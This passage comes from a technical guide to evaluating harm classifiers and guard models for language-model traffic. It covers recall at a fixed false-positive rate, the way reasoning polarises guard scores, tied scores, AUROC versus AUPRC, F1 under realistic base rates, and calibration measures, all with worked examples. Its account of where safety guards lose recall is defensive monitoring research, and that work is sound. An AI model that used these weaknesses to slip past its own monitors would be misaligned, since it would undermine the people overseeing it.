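Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarisation, the crowding of scores near 0 and 1. After reasoning, most of the fine-tuned safety classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many for texts it misclassified. Without reasoning, more scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7. They also cut the reasoning off after each token and read the score. For one harmless prompt, the score rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms rose too, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because false alarms are by definition benign texts that end with high scores.

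Na points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) that recall at a fixed FPR, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, which polarisation need not change. Recall falls when confident errors overtake correct verdicts, or when scores that used to differ become equal.

Both can happen on the twelve exchanges without accuracy changing. Suppose first that the score of the benign exchange at 0.70 rises to 0.98. That exchange was already a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5, so accuracy at that threshold stays at 83.3%. But two benign exchanges now score higher than every harmful one except the one at 0.99, so recall at an FPR of 12.5% drops from 75% to 25%.

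Suppose instead that the scores of the six exchanges at 0.60 or above all change to 1 and the other six scores change to 0. Accuracy is again unchanged. A threshold can now flag only the top six exchanges, all twelve or none, with FPRs of 25%, 100% and 0 respectively. A developer who limits the FPR to 12.5% therefore has to flag none, and recall is zero.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a guard that reads text and images and reasons before giving its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. If more than 1% of benign cases share the top score, a developer who wants a false positive rate of at most 1% can't flag any case with that score, including the harmful ones. Na reports that the guard retained only "about ten percent of its recall" at this limit.

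A developer can partly remedy ties. If rounding caused them, the developer can use the difference between the two logits to separate cases whose probabilities both print as 1.000. If the ties are real, the developer can flag a random part of the tied group. Flagging half of the six tied exchanges at random would give, on average, an FPR of 12.5% and a recall of 50%. That meets the limit, but chance then determines which harmful exchanges go unflagged.

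Ties also explain why asking a model to state its confidence works badly. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each safety verdict, and compared it with the score from the label tokens. At an FPR of 1%, the token score gave a recall of 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. The stated confidence gave 10.0% and 15.5%, and without reasoning its recall was zero on five of the nine test sets. The two scores ranked cases similarly overall, with rank correlations above 0.8. But the model used few distinct confidence values, so many cases tied and no threshold could separate them.

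The wording of the prompt also affects recall. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, though it still did better without reasoning.

Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better. For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, the average reached a recall of 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues say that the average consistently matches or beats the better mode, which slightly overstates their results. On the safety sets, it came close to the better mode or just above it for most of the general-purpose models, but for Qwen2.5-32B its recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% for the mode without reasoning. Averaging also requires the developer to run the classifier twice, including a full run with reasoning.

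### Later tests of the finding

In a study of text guards, Na disputes half of the result, the claim that reasoning improves accuracy. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same data with and without written reasoning. The two versions performed almost equally, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. At low FPRs, Na's figures show the same pattern as the earlier ones. At a 1% FPR, a small classifier that gives only a label had a recall of 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. These two have different architectures, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. Chegini and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of reasoning because they compared each model with itself. The image guard finding is also Na's, so it and the text guard finding aren't independent confirmations of each other.

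Na's measurements also complicate the proposed mechanism. Regenerating the reasoning changed the final verdict on only about 5% of inputs, and a probe's reading of harmfulness was about 0.67 both early and late in the reasoning. Chegini and colleagues saw scores rise, but they measured this only on false alarms and took the scores from the label tokens instead of a probe. Perhaps reasoning mostly makes the model more confident in a verdict it would have given anyway, but neither study tests this directly.

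A possible counterexample is gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard from OpenAI that reasons about a written policy. With all four text guards set to the same FPR of 1%, Karne found that it flagged the most indirect requests (59%) but the fewest blunt ones (76%). It has 120 billion parameters, about fifteen times the size of the other three, so its success on indirect requests doesn't show that reasoning helped.

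### Is the chosen rate arbitrary?

There is no mathematical reason to set the limit at 1%, and a small change in the limit can greatly change the measured recall. For one detector and one family of attacks, Tehabsim and colleagues found that recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. The same detector would therefore look nearly useless against those attacks at a 5% limit and perfect at an 8% limit.

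Reporting recall at several FPR limits answers much of this objection. Karne varied the FPR from 0.1% to 10% and found at every setting that the text guards caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of 1%. Chegini and colleagues also give recall at 5%, which shows that the Lynx-8B result does depend on that choice. A plot with a logarithmic FPR axis shows the whole range.

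The limit should also be based on the application, and some common limits aren't. Tehabsim and colleagues include 5% so that readers can compare their results with earlier papers, but treat 1% as more realistic. On the million exchanges, a 5% limit would allow up to 49,950 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set a much lower limit of 0.1% for a system meant for real users. Their limit applies to the flag rate, which is close to the FPR when harm is rare.

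### Fixing something else

An evaluator can instead fix recall and compare FPRs. Research on detecting inputs unlike a model's training data commonly does this, with recall set at 95%. A third option is to fix the number of flags that reviewers have time to read and count the harmful exchanges among that many top-scoring cases. The last option is to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, then choose the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of errors. Kramár and colleagues take this approach with the weighted error they use for their probes.

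These rules can rank classifiers differently. The table shows the results of each rule for the invented classifiers X and Y, whose ROC curves cross, on the million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| FPR fixed at 1% | 200 caught | 600 caught |
| Recall fixed at 90% | 99,900 false alarms | 699,300 false alarms |
| Budget of 10,000 flags | 196 caught | 567 caught |
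| Budget of 100,000 flags | 894 caught | 699 caught |
| Lowest weighted sum, a miss counting as 100 false alarms | 89,990 | 49,990 |
| Lowest weighted sum, a miss counting as 1,000 false alarms | 199,900 | 399,900 |

Y is better when the limit on false alarms is strict, the budget is small, or misses carry little weight. X is better when the application needs high recall or has many reviewers. Under the weighted sum, X becomes the better choice when a miss counts as more than about 300 false alarms.

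The weighted sum is the most complete of the four because it accounts for both kinds of error and the base rate, but it also needs the most information. *CT0* (2026) describes a fast classifier for harmful requests. Lowering its threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised its recall from 88.9% to 95.5% and its FPR from 6.7% to 16.2%. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the lower threshold would produce more than 1,400 extra false alarms for each extra harmful request it caught. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer, because the benign requests in that test imitated attacks, but a developer would still have to decide how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm and estimate the base rate before calling either threshold better.

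For a classifier that blocks traffic automatically, a fixed FPR is usually the best choice because it limits the share of legitimate requests that the classifier refuses, however many attacks there are. Chu and colleagues track the FPR for a similar reason. In their experience of running a guard, false alarms made the service worse for users and more expensive to maintain. Fixing recall would be risky here because it puts no limit on the FPR, as Y's 699,300 false alarms show.

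Fixing recall makes more sense for the first stage of a sequence, where a false positive only sends an exchange to a better classifier. OpenAI's topical biology classifier, for example, has a recall target of 95%. Harmful exchanges that the first stage misses never reach the second, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the first stage's. However, a threshold set this way depends on the harmful examples in the test set. If new attacks score lower than those examples, real recall will be below the target, and benign traffic can't be used to detect the shortfall.

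A fixed budget of flags suits human review, because reviewers can read only so many exchanges in a day. At a fixed FPR, the length of the queue also depends on the base rate, because reviewers read the true positives as well as the false ones. With Y's threshold set for an FPR of 1%, the queue is normally 10,590 exchanges per million. If an organised attack raised the number of harmful exchanges to 20,000 per million, the queue would grow to 21,800. A budget of 10,000 flags would keep the workload constant, but reviewers would see only 28% of the harmful exchanges, down from 57%. A team that works to a budget therefore needs a way to add reviewers, or to block the highest-scoring exchanges automatically, when scores start to rise.

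Review also needs scores that distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones. Na tested this with a guard that gives a label without reasoning and whose scores spread over the whole range. When the guard passed on the half of the cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Half of all traffic is far too much for people to read, but a second classifier could handle it. The reasoning guard whose scores were nearly all 0 or 1 would have almost no doubtful cases to pass on, and if more cases scored 1 than reviewers could read, they could not use the scores to decide which to read first.

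## Precision-recall curves, F1 and the effect of rarity

Precision is the most useful rate for reviewers who work through a queue of flagged exchanges. Unlike recall and the FPR, it depends on how common harm is in the traffic, and so do two summary measures built on it, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A classifier's precision or F1 can therefore be very different in use than on a benchmark.

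### Precision at a given base rate

Let π be the base rate. A share π of all exchanges is harmful, and the classifier correctly flags recall × π of the total. A share 1 − π is benign, and it wrongly flags FPR × (1 − π) of the total. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + FPR × (1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule, which here turns the chance of a flag given harm (recall) into the chance of harm given a flag (precision).

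For the million exchanges, with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the formula gives a precision of 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%, as before. On a benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign exchanges, the same classifier flags 900 harmful exchanges and 10 benign ones, so its precision is 900/910, or 98.9%.

The formula is easier to use as a ratio of correct flags to false alarms:

TP / FP = (recall / FPR) × (π / (1 − π))

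Here recall is 90 times the FPR. The benchmark has one positive for each negative, so the classifier makes 90 correct flags for each false alarm. The million exchanges have one positive for every 999 negatives, so it raises about 11 false alarms for each correct flag. At that base rate, half the flags would be correct only if recall were 999 times the FPR, which means an FPR of about 0.09% at 90% recall.

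### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A classifier needs both good precision and good recall for a high F1, because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values. On the benchmark, F1 is 1,800 / (1,800 + 10 + 100), or 0.94. On the million exchanges, it is 1,800 / (1,800 + 9,990 + 100), or 0.15. The table shows how precision and F1 change with the base rate when recall stays at 90% and the FPR at 1%.

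| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 95.7% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

A classifier's benchmark F1 and the base rate in use aren't enough to calculate its F1 in use. A second classifier with a recall of 99% and an FPR of 11.1% would also have an F1 of 0.94 on the benchmark, with 990 correct flags, 111 false alarms and 10 misses. On the million exchanges, it would raise 110,889 false alarms, compared with 9,990 for the first classifier, and its F1 would be 0.02 rather than 0.15.

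A threshold chosen to maximise F1 on a benchmark can also be wrong for real traffic. On the twelve exchanges, the best threshold by F1 is 0.60, where F1 is 0.80. Replacing each benign exchange with ten copies lowers F1 at that threshold to 0.29 and moves the best threshold to 0.99, where F1 is 0.40. At 0.99 the classifier catches only one harmful exchange in four, which may not be what the application needs. F1 weights a miss and a false alarm equally, and few developers would choose that weighting if they thought about the consequences of each error.

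In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should have its best expected value when a model outputs the true probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or weigh the consequences of errors properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both.

A benchmark F1 is still useful for comparing classifiers on the same cases at the thresholds their developers intend to use. To predict performance elsewhere, a developer needs recall and the FPR. If a paper gives only F1, the FPR and the benchmark's base rate, recall can be recovered:

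recall = F1 × (π + FPR × (1 − π)) / (π × (2 − F1))

For the benchmark above, this again gives 90%. The developer can then put recall, the FPR and a different base rate into the formula for precision. The result is accurate only to the extent that the harmful and benign cases in deployment resemble those in the benchmark.

### Drawing the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The table shows both as the threshold is lowered through the twelve exchanges. The last column gives the precision when each benign exchange is replaced by ten copies, which leaves recall unchanged.

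| Threshold | Newly flagged | Recall | Precision | Precision, benign × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | harmful | 25% | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 0.97 | benign | 25% | 1/2 = 50% | 1/11 = 9.1% |
| 0.95 | harmful | 50% | 2/3 = 66.7% | 2/12 = 16.7% |
| 0.90 | harmful | 75% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/13 = 23.1% |
| 0.70 | benign | 75% | 3/5 = 60% | 3/23 = 13.0% |
| 0.60 | harmful | 100% | 4/6 = 66.7% | 4/24 = 16.7% |
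| 0.40 | benign | 100% | 4/7 = 57.1% | 4/34 = 11.8% |
| 0.02 | the last five, all benign | 100% | 4/12 = 33.3% | 4/84 = 4.8% |

Unlike a ROC curve, which only moves up or to the right, a precision-recall curve zigzags, because precision drops whenever a benign exchange is flagged and rises again when a harmful one is. A perfect classifier's curve would stay at 100% precision until recall reached 100%.

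The usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve is average precision, the mean of the precision values found by setting the threshold at each harmful exchange's score in turn. For the twelve exchanges it is (1 + 0.667 + 0.75 + 0.667) / 4, or 0.77. With the benign exchanges copied it falls to (1 + 0.167 + 0.231 + 0.167) / 4, or 0.39, while AUROC stays at 0.875. Like AUROC, average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores are poor estimates of probability.

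Average precision fell from 0.77 to 0.39 because the base rate fell, not because the classifier became worse. Random scores have an expected precision equal to the base rate at any threshold, so on a large test set their AUPRC is close to the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, call this the moving baseline of the plot. The baseline is 0.33 for the original mix and 0.048 after the copying, so 0.39 is about eight times its baseline, while 0.77 is only 2.3 times its baseline. (On very small test sets, the average precision of random scores tends to be higher than the base rate. Its mean over all possible orders of twelve exchanges, four of them harmful, is 0.46.) An AUPRC of 0.39 can be excellent or worse than chance, depending on the base rate of the test set, so a paper should always report both.

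One proposed remedy rescales precision. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing model performance, implements a measure by Flach and colleagues called precision gain, (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision). At a threshold of 0.8, it is 0.83 for the twelve exchanges both before and after the copying, because precision gain equals 1 − FPR / recall, which doesn't contain the base rate. The matching curve also rescales recall, and *meval* reports that the original way of computing the area under it can break down on small, imbalanced samples, which are common in tests for rare harms.

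### Joining the points

Two neighbouring points on a ROC curve can be joined with a straight line, because a developer can reach any point on that line by choosing at random, case by case, which of the two thresholds to apply. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows that a straight line on a precision-recall plot usually overstates the precision such a mixture can achieve.

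Their example has 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. One threshold gives 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and a lower one gives 10 and 30. Moving between them adds five false positives for each extra true positive, so 7 true positives come with 15 false positives, and precision is 7/22, or 0.318. A straight line between the two points on the precision-recall plot would give 0.40.

Linear interpolation can greatly overstate the area under the curve when points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich also describe a dataset of 433 positives and 56,164 negatives with a single measured point, at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while correct interpolation gives 0.031.

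Points on the curve are far apart when many scores tie. Suppose a guard returns only a verdict on each of the twelve exchanges, using a threshold of 0.8. The curve then has one point at a recall and precision of 75%, and another where everything is flagged. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from a recall of zero and a precision of 1, gives an area of 0.79. Correct interpolation gives 0.68 and average precision gives 0.65. With straight lines, the verdicts appear to rank the exchanges better than the full scores do, although the verdicts contain less information. Average precision avoids this mistake because it doesn't draw lines between points.

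### The argument for AUPRC when positives are rare

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when positives are rare, often citing Davis and Goadrich or Saito and Rehmsmeier. Most steps in the argument for this preference are sound.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that a classifier wrongly flags, so when benign cases are very numerous, a large change in the number of false alarms barely changes it. On the million exchanges, 9,990 extra false alarms raise the FPR by one percentage point. The same false alarms cut precision from 8.3% to 4.3%, because precision compares false alarms with true positives instead of true negatives.

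Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, it found 500 of the positives, with 160 false alarms in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but its point on the ROC plot did not move. Davis and Goadrich show a similar case from cancer detection. Two algorithms both look close to perfect on a ROC plot, but the precision-recall plot shows a clear gap between them and much room for improvement.

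This is a good reason to draw the precision-recall curve, but the curve can be calculated from the ROC curve and the base rate, so it adds no information to them. Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a fixed dataset, every point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other with the same confusion matrix, except where recall is zero. They also proved that if one classifier's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on one plot, the same is true on the other plot. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore favour different classifiers only if the curves cross.

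Another argument for AUPRC is that when curves do cross, users often care most about the top-scoring cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, one of which placed more of its positives at the very top. That classifier had the higher AUPRC on both the balanced and the imbalanced set, which suggests that the extra weight AUPRC gives to the top of the ranking has little to do with rarity. Davis and Goadrich give a more extreme example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has a higher AUROC of 0.875 but an AUPRC of only 0.038.

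Even when positives are rare, whether AUPRC is the better way to choose between classifiers depends on how the results will be used. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory molecules. On a set from a worm genome, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886) but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and the highest AUPRC, 0.106. At one threshold, MiRFinder found about a quarter of the genes, and about a quarter of its flags were right. A biologist with money to test a few dozen candidates should choose MiRFinder. One who needs to find most of the genes in the same set, and can tolerate many false leads, may do better with RNAmicro.

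### McDermott's reply

McDermott and colleagues reject that last step. They start from the formula for AUROC given earlier, one minus the average FPR when each harmful exchange's score *t* serves as the threshold in turn, and write AUPRC in the same form:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [FPR(*t*) / flag rate(*t*)]

On the twelve exchanges, dividing the four FPRs (0, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25) by their flag rates (1/12, 3/12, 4/12 and 6/12) gives 0, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.344. Multiplying the mean by the benign share of 2/3 gives 0.229, and subtracting that from 1 gives an AUPRC of 0.771, the same as average precision.

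The only difference from AUROC, apart from the fixed factor for the base rate, is the division by the flag rate. AUROC gives every false alarm the same weight, whereas this division gives much more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where few exchanges are flagged.

Swapping two adjacent items that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but McDermott and colleagues state that a swap higher up always raises AUPRC by more. In the example, swapping the items scored 0.97 and 0.95 raises average precision from 0.771 to 0.854, while swapping those scored 0.70 and 0.60 raises it only to 0.804.

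This rule has exceptions for average precision. If *n* exchanges score at or above the harmful one before the swap, the gain is proportional to the precision at that point divided by *n* − 1. The gain therefore shrinks down the ranking as long as precision doesn't rise, but it can grow if precision rises fast enough. Suppose a ranking has four benign exchanges at the top, then five harmful ones, one benign and one harmful. Correcting the lower mistake adds more to average precision (0.0091) than correcting the upper one (0.0083). Such rankings are unusual for a good classifier, whose precision is highest at the top, so the rule generally holds.

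In their last theorem, McDermott and colleagues consider two groups with different base rates. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for a group in which positives are very rare, most of that group's cases have low scores, and correcting mistakes among low-scoring cases raises AUPRC only a little. They prove that, as this group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only the other group.

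McDermott and colleagues first tested this with simulated data, using two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and an overall AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, they made whichever correction raised the chosen metric most at each of 50 steps. In the other, they tried 15 random shuffles of the scores at each of 25 steps, moving cases by up to three places, and kept the best shuffle. When they selected by AUROC, both groups improved together. When they selected by AUPRC, the group with the higher base rate improved much more, and in the shuffling version the other group's AUROC fell. The simulations were small, with 100 or 200 cases per group, so a base rate of 1% means one or two positives, though they repeated each version on 20 random datasets.

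The results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets from fairness research, grouped people by sex or race, and varied the weight given to each group. They then checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to favour the group with the higher base rate. The results were mixed where the base rates were similar. Where the rates differed more, AUPRC was more strongly associated than AUROC with an advantage for the higher-rate group. This difference between the metrics grew with the gap in base rates (rank correlation 0.905), but the correlation was based on only eight combinations of dataset and attribute.

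For harm classifiers, the groups could be languages or topics. If sexual content is harmful far more often than questions about biology, a developer who selects models by AUPRC may mostly improve performance on sexual content. None of these experiments tested guard models, but the mechanism would be the same.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC when classes are imbalanced, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 gave no citation for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The paper most often cited wrongly was by Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve for skewed data but don't say that the area under it should replace AUROC.

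### Choosing between the two areas

Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee usable precision, and that a plot of precision makes this obvious, but rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC for model selection, as McDermott and colleagues argue. Two other papers support McDermott and colleagues. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations and a real case to show that ROC curves are robust to imbalance. They add that AUPRC mixes the effect of imbalance with the classifier's performance in a way that is hard to undo. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, and say that AUPRC is usually lower under imbalance because it measures something else.

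But McDermott and colleagues' advice to use AUROC when no particular use is in mind helps less with harm classifiers. They treat all mistakes alike in that case because nobody knows yet which ones will matter. The developer of a filter for a public chatbot already knows that an FPR of 30% is unacceptable, so correcting mistakes in that part of the ranking doesn't help. McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUROC when misses are especially harmful, although by their own account the ideal metric would then favour corrections among low scores, and AUROC weights all corrections equally. They recommend AUPRC where false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern. In automatic blocking, false alarms are often much worse than misses, but fairness between groups usually is a concern.

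The invented classifiers X and Y from earlier illustrate a further problem with AUPRC when the test set has an unrealistic mix. X has the higher AUROC, but Y has three times the recall at an FPR of 1%.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.906 | 0.827 |
| AUPRC, half of the cases harmful | 0.895 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC, 0.1% of the cases harmful | 0.012 | 0.036 |

AUPRC favours X on a balanced benchmark, as AUROC does, but favours Y at a realistic base rate. A developer who chooses AUPRC because harm is rare therefore loses its advantage by computing it on a benchmark where harm is common. Reweighting the benign cases to match the expected base rate would fix this, if the developer can estimate that rate. Recall at a fixed low FPR would favour Y on either test set.

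The older claim still appears in recent work. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, repeats that AUROC can mislead when positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier as evidence that AUPRC is superior, and adds that the many normal cases may dominate AUROC. But the number of normal cases alone doesn't change AUROC's value, as the copied exchanges showed.

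For applications that must limit the share of false alarms among flags, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas and instead measures recall subject to that limit. If at least 70% of flags must be correct, the classifier in the twelve exchanges can reach a recall of 75%, but only 25% after the benign exchanges are copied. This measure suits a review team that must avoid spending most of its time on false alarms, but unlike a limit on the FPR, it needs a test set with a realistic base rate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues instead for judging probability forecasts over a range of thresholds and base rates.

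### How papers on guard models report results

Two early papers, on OpenAI's moderation model and on Meta's Llama Guard, used AUPRC as their main measure. More recent papers often compare guards by F1, which needs only a verdict from each model. Chu and colleagues report both for TWGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3 they trained further on Taiwanese prompts.

Chu and colleagues compute AUPRC from the first-token score described earlier, which is one minus the token's probability when the verdict is "safe". They use the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines. This has little effect if the scores are well spread out, but it can distort the area if many of them tie at 0 or 1. The score can also put cases in the wrong order when other tokens have much of the probability. For example, if a guard gives "safe" 0.40 and "unsafe" 0.30, it answers "safe",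 but the case scores 0.60, higher than a case judged "unsafe" with a probability of 0.57.

Their test set has 665 prompts, of which 20% are unsafe. The middle columns below show published results for Llama Guard 3 and for two versions of TWGuard, one trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts and the other on a set in which 7.18% were unsafe. The last two columns are calculated using the formula for precision with a base rate of 0.23%, the share of unsafe prompts that annotators found in real conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot.

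| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | Precision at 0.23% | F1 at 0.23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 5% | 0.09 |
| TWGuard, balanced training | 0.950 | 0.962 | 19% | 0.32 |
| TWGuard, 7.18% unsafe | 0.970 | 0.965 | 54% | 0.68 |

The two versions of TWGuard differ by only 0.003 in F1 on the test set. At the lower base rate, however, fewer than a fifth of the balanced version's flags would be correct, compared with more than half of the other version's. This is because the balanced version raised five false alarms among the 532 safe prompts, while the other raised one. With so few errors, the figures in the last two columns are very rough. They may also be too favourable, because Chu and colleagues drew the safe prompts from those that automatic filters had rated low in toxicity, and real traffic includes harder ones. The true base rate is probably somewhat above 0.23%, which would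 raise precision for all three guards.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning that language models write before answering, and on their final responses. They define the FPR and the miss rate but rank the guards by F1, which they describe as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments. Of their 1,993 prompts, 57% are unsafe, so a useless guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 0.73. Six of the 18 guards scored lower than that on prompts, including Llama Guard 4, with 0.665.

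The mix of safe and unsafe texts also affects Wu and colleagues' finding that reasoning is harder to judge than prompts, because 57% of the prompts are unsafe but only 46% of the reasoning texts are. A hypothetical guard with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 15% on both would have an F1 of 0.894 on the prompts and 0.867 on the reasoning, a drop of 2.7 points due to the mix alone. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on reasoning, dropped by 4.0 points, so the mix could account for much of the difference. It can't account for WildGuard's drop of almost 27 points. The mix has little effect on the comparison between reasoning and final responses, because 45% of the responses are unsafe, and most of the guards did worse on reasoning than on responses.

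## Calibration and miscalibration of the scores

AUROC, average precision and recall at a fixed FPR don't measure whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. This matters to anyone who uses the score as a probability, for example to estimate how much harmful traffic a service gets in a day.

### Harm scores and confidence

A classifier's harm scores are calibrated if, among all exchanges with a score of *s*, a share *s* are harmful:

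P(harmful | score = *s*) = *s*, for every *s*

If this holds, the scores add up, on average, to the number of harmful exchanges. The scores of the twelve exchanges add up to 6.18, but only four exchanges are harmful, so the scores seem to overstate harm by about half. (With so few cases, some of the gap could be chance.)

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) test this kind of calibration in *ProbGuard*. Their guard uses the first few tokens of a reply to predict the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe. They had the model complete each opening 16 times, used a judge to label the results, and compared the prediction with the fraction labelled unsafe. For one model and one dataset, the mean squared difference between the two was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the strongest rival that also checks unfinished replies. The test favours ProbGuard because the same judge produced its training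 targets. The test also measures agreement with the judge's labels, which may differ from actual harm.

Most studies of guard models measure something else. Liu and colleagues define calibration in terms of confidence, which is the probability that a guard gives to the label it chose. At a threshold of 0.5, confidence is *s* for a flagged exchange and 1 − *s* for any other, and the condition becomes

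P(verdict is correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*, for every *c*

Calibrated harm scores guarantee calibrated confidence, but the reverse isn't true. On the twelve exchanges, average confidence is 83.7% and 83.3% of the verdicts are right, which looks almost perfect even though the same scores overstate harm by half. A guard that overstates harm is too confident when it flags and not confident enough when it passes, and here the two errors cancel. The six flagged exchanges have an average confidence of 85%, but only 67% of those verdicts are right. The other six have an average confidence of 82%, and all of those verdicts are right.

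### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Few exchanges share exactly the same score, so evaluators group similar scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of harmful exchanges in each bin against the bin's mean score. Calibrated scores give points on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores overstate harm. With four bins of equal width, the twelve exchanges give these points:

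| Scores | Exchanges | Mean score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 4 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.093 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | 0.650 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 4 | 0.953 | 0.75 | 0.203 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |share harmful in bin *b* − mean score in bin *b*|

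Here *n*_b is the number of cases in bin *b* and *N* is the total. For the twelve exchanges, ECE is (4 × 0.093 + 2 × 0.350 + 2 × 0.150 + 4 × 0.203) / 12, or 0.182. The confidence version replaces the share of harmful cases with accuracy and the mean score with mean confidence. With two bins split at a confidence of 0.75, this version gives an ECE of only 0.07.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls ECE the most common calibration measure in deep learning. ECE depends on how the scores are binned. With ten equal bins instead of four, the ECE of the harm scores rises from 0.182 to 0.265. Bins with few cases also bias ECE upwards, because chance gaps between the average score and the share of harmful cases count as error in either direction. If a bin holds ten cases with a score of 0.5, and 0.5 is the true probability of harm, the harmful share will still differ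 from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. With a thousand cases, the average gap would be about 0.013.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the classifier's score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a benign one. Lower is better, and for the twelve exchanges it is 0.159. A classifier that gave every exchange the base rate of one third would get 0.222.

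The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, where discrimination means the ability to separate harmful exchanges from benign ones. To split them, one can ask how low the Brier score could go if the scores changed but never reversed their order. The best choice gives the six lowest exchanges a score of 0, the two at 0.60 and 0.70 a score of 1/2, the three from 0.90 to 0.97 a score of 2/3, and the top one a score of 1. The Brier score is then 0.097. Therefore

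Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

0.159 = 0.062 − 0.125 + 0.222

Miscalibration is the drop from 0.159 to 0.097, or 0.062. Discrimination is the difference between 0.097 and the uncertainty, 0.222, which is the result of predicting the base rate for every case. This makes discrimination 0.125. On a set this small, the split exaggerates both, because the new scores are fitted to the same cases they are tested on.

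Halving every score shows what each measure responds to.

| | Original scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Average precision | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Sum of the scores (four exchanges are harmful) | 6.18 | 3.09 |
| ECE of harm scores, four bins | 0.182 | 0.165 |
| ECE of confidence, two bins | 0.070 | 0.165 |
| Brier score | 0.159 | 0.146 |
| Miscalibration | 0.062 | 0.049 |
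| Discrimination | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

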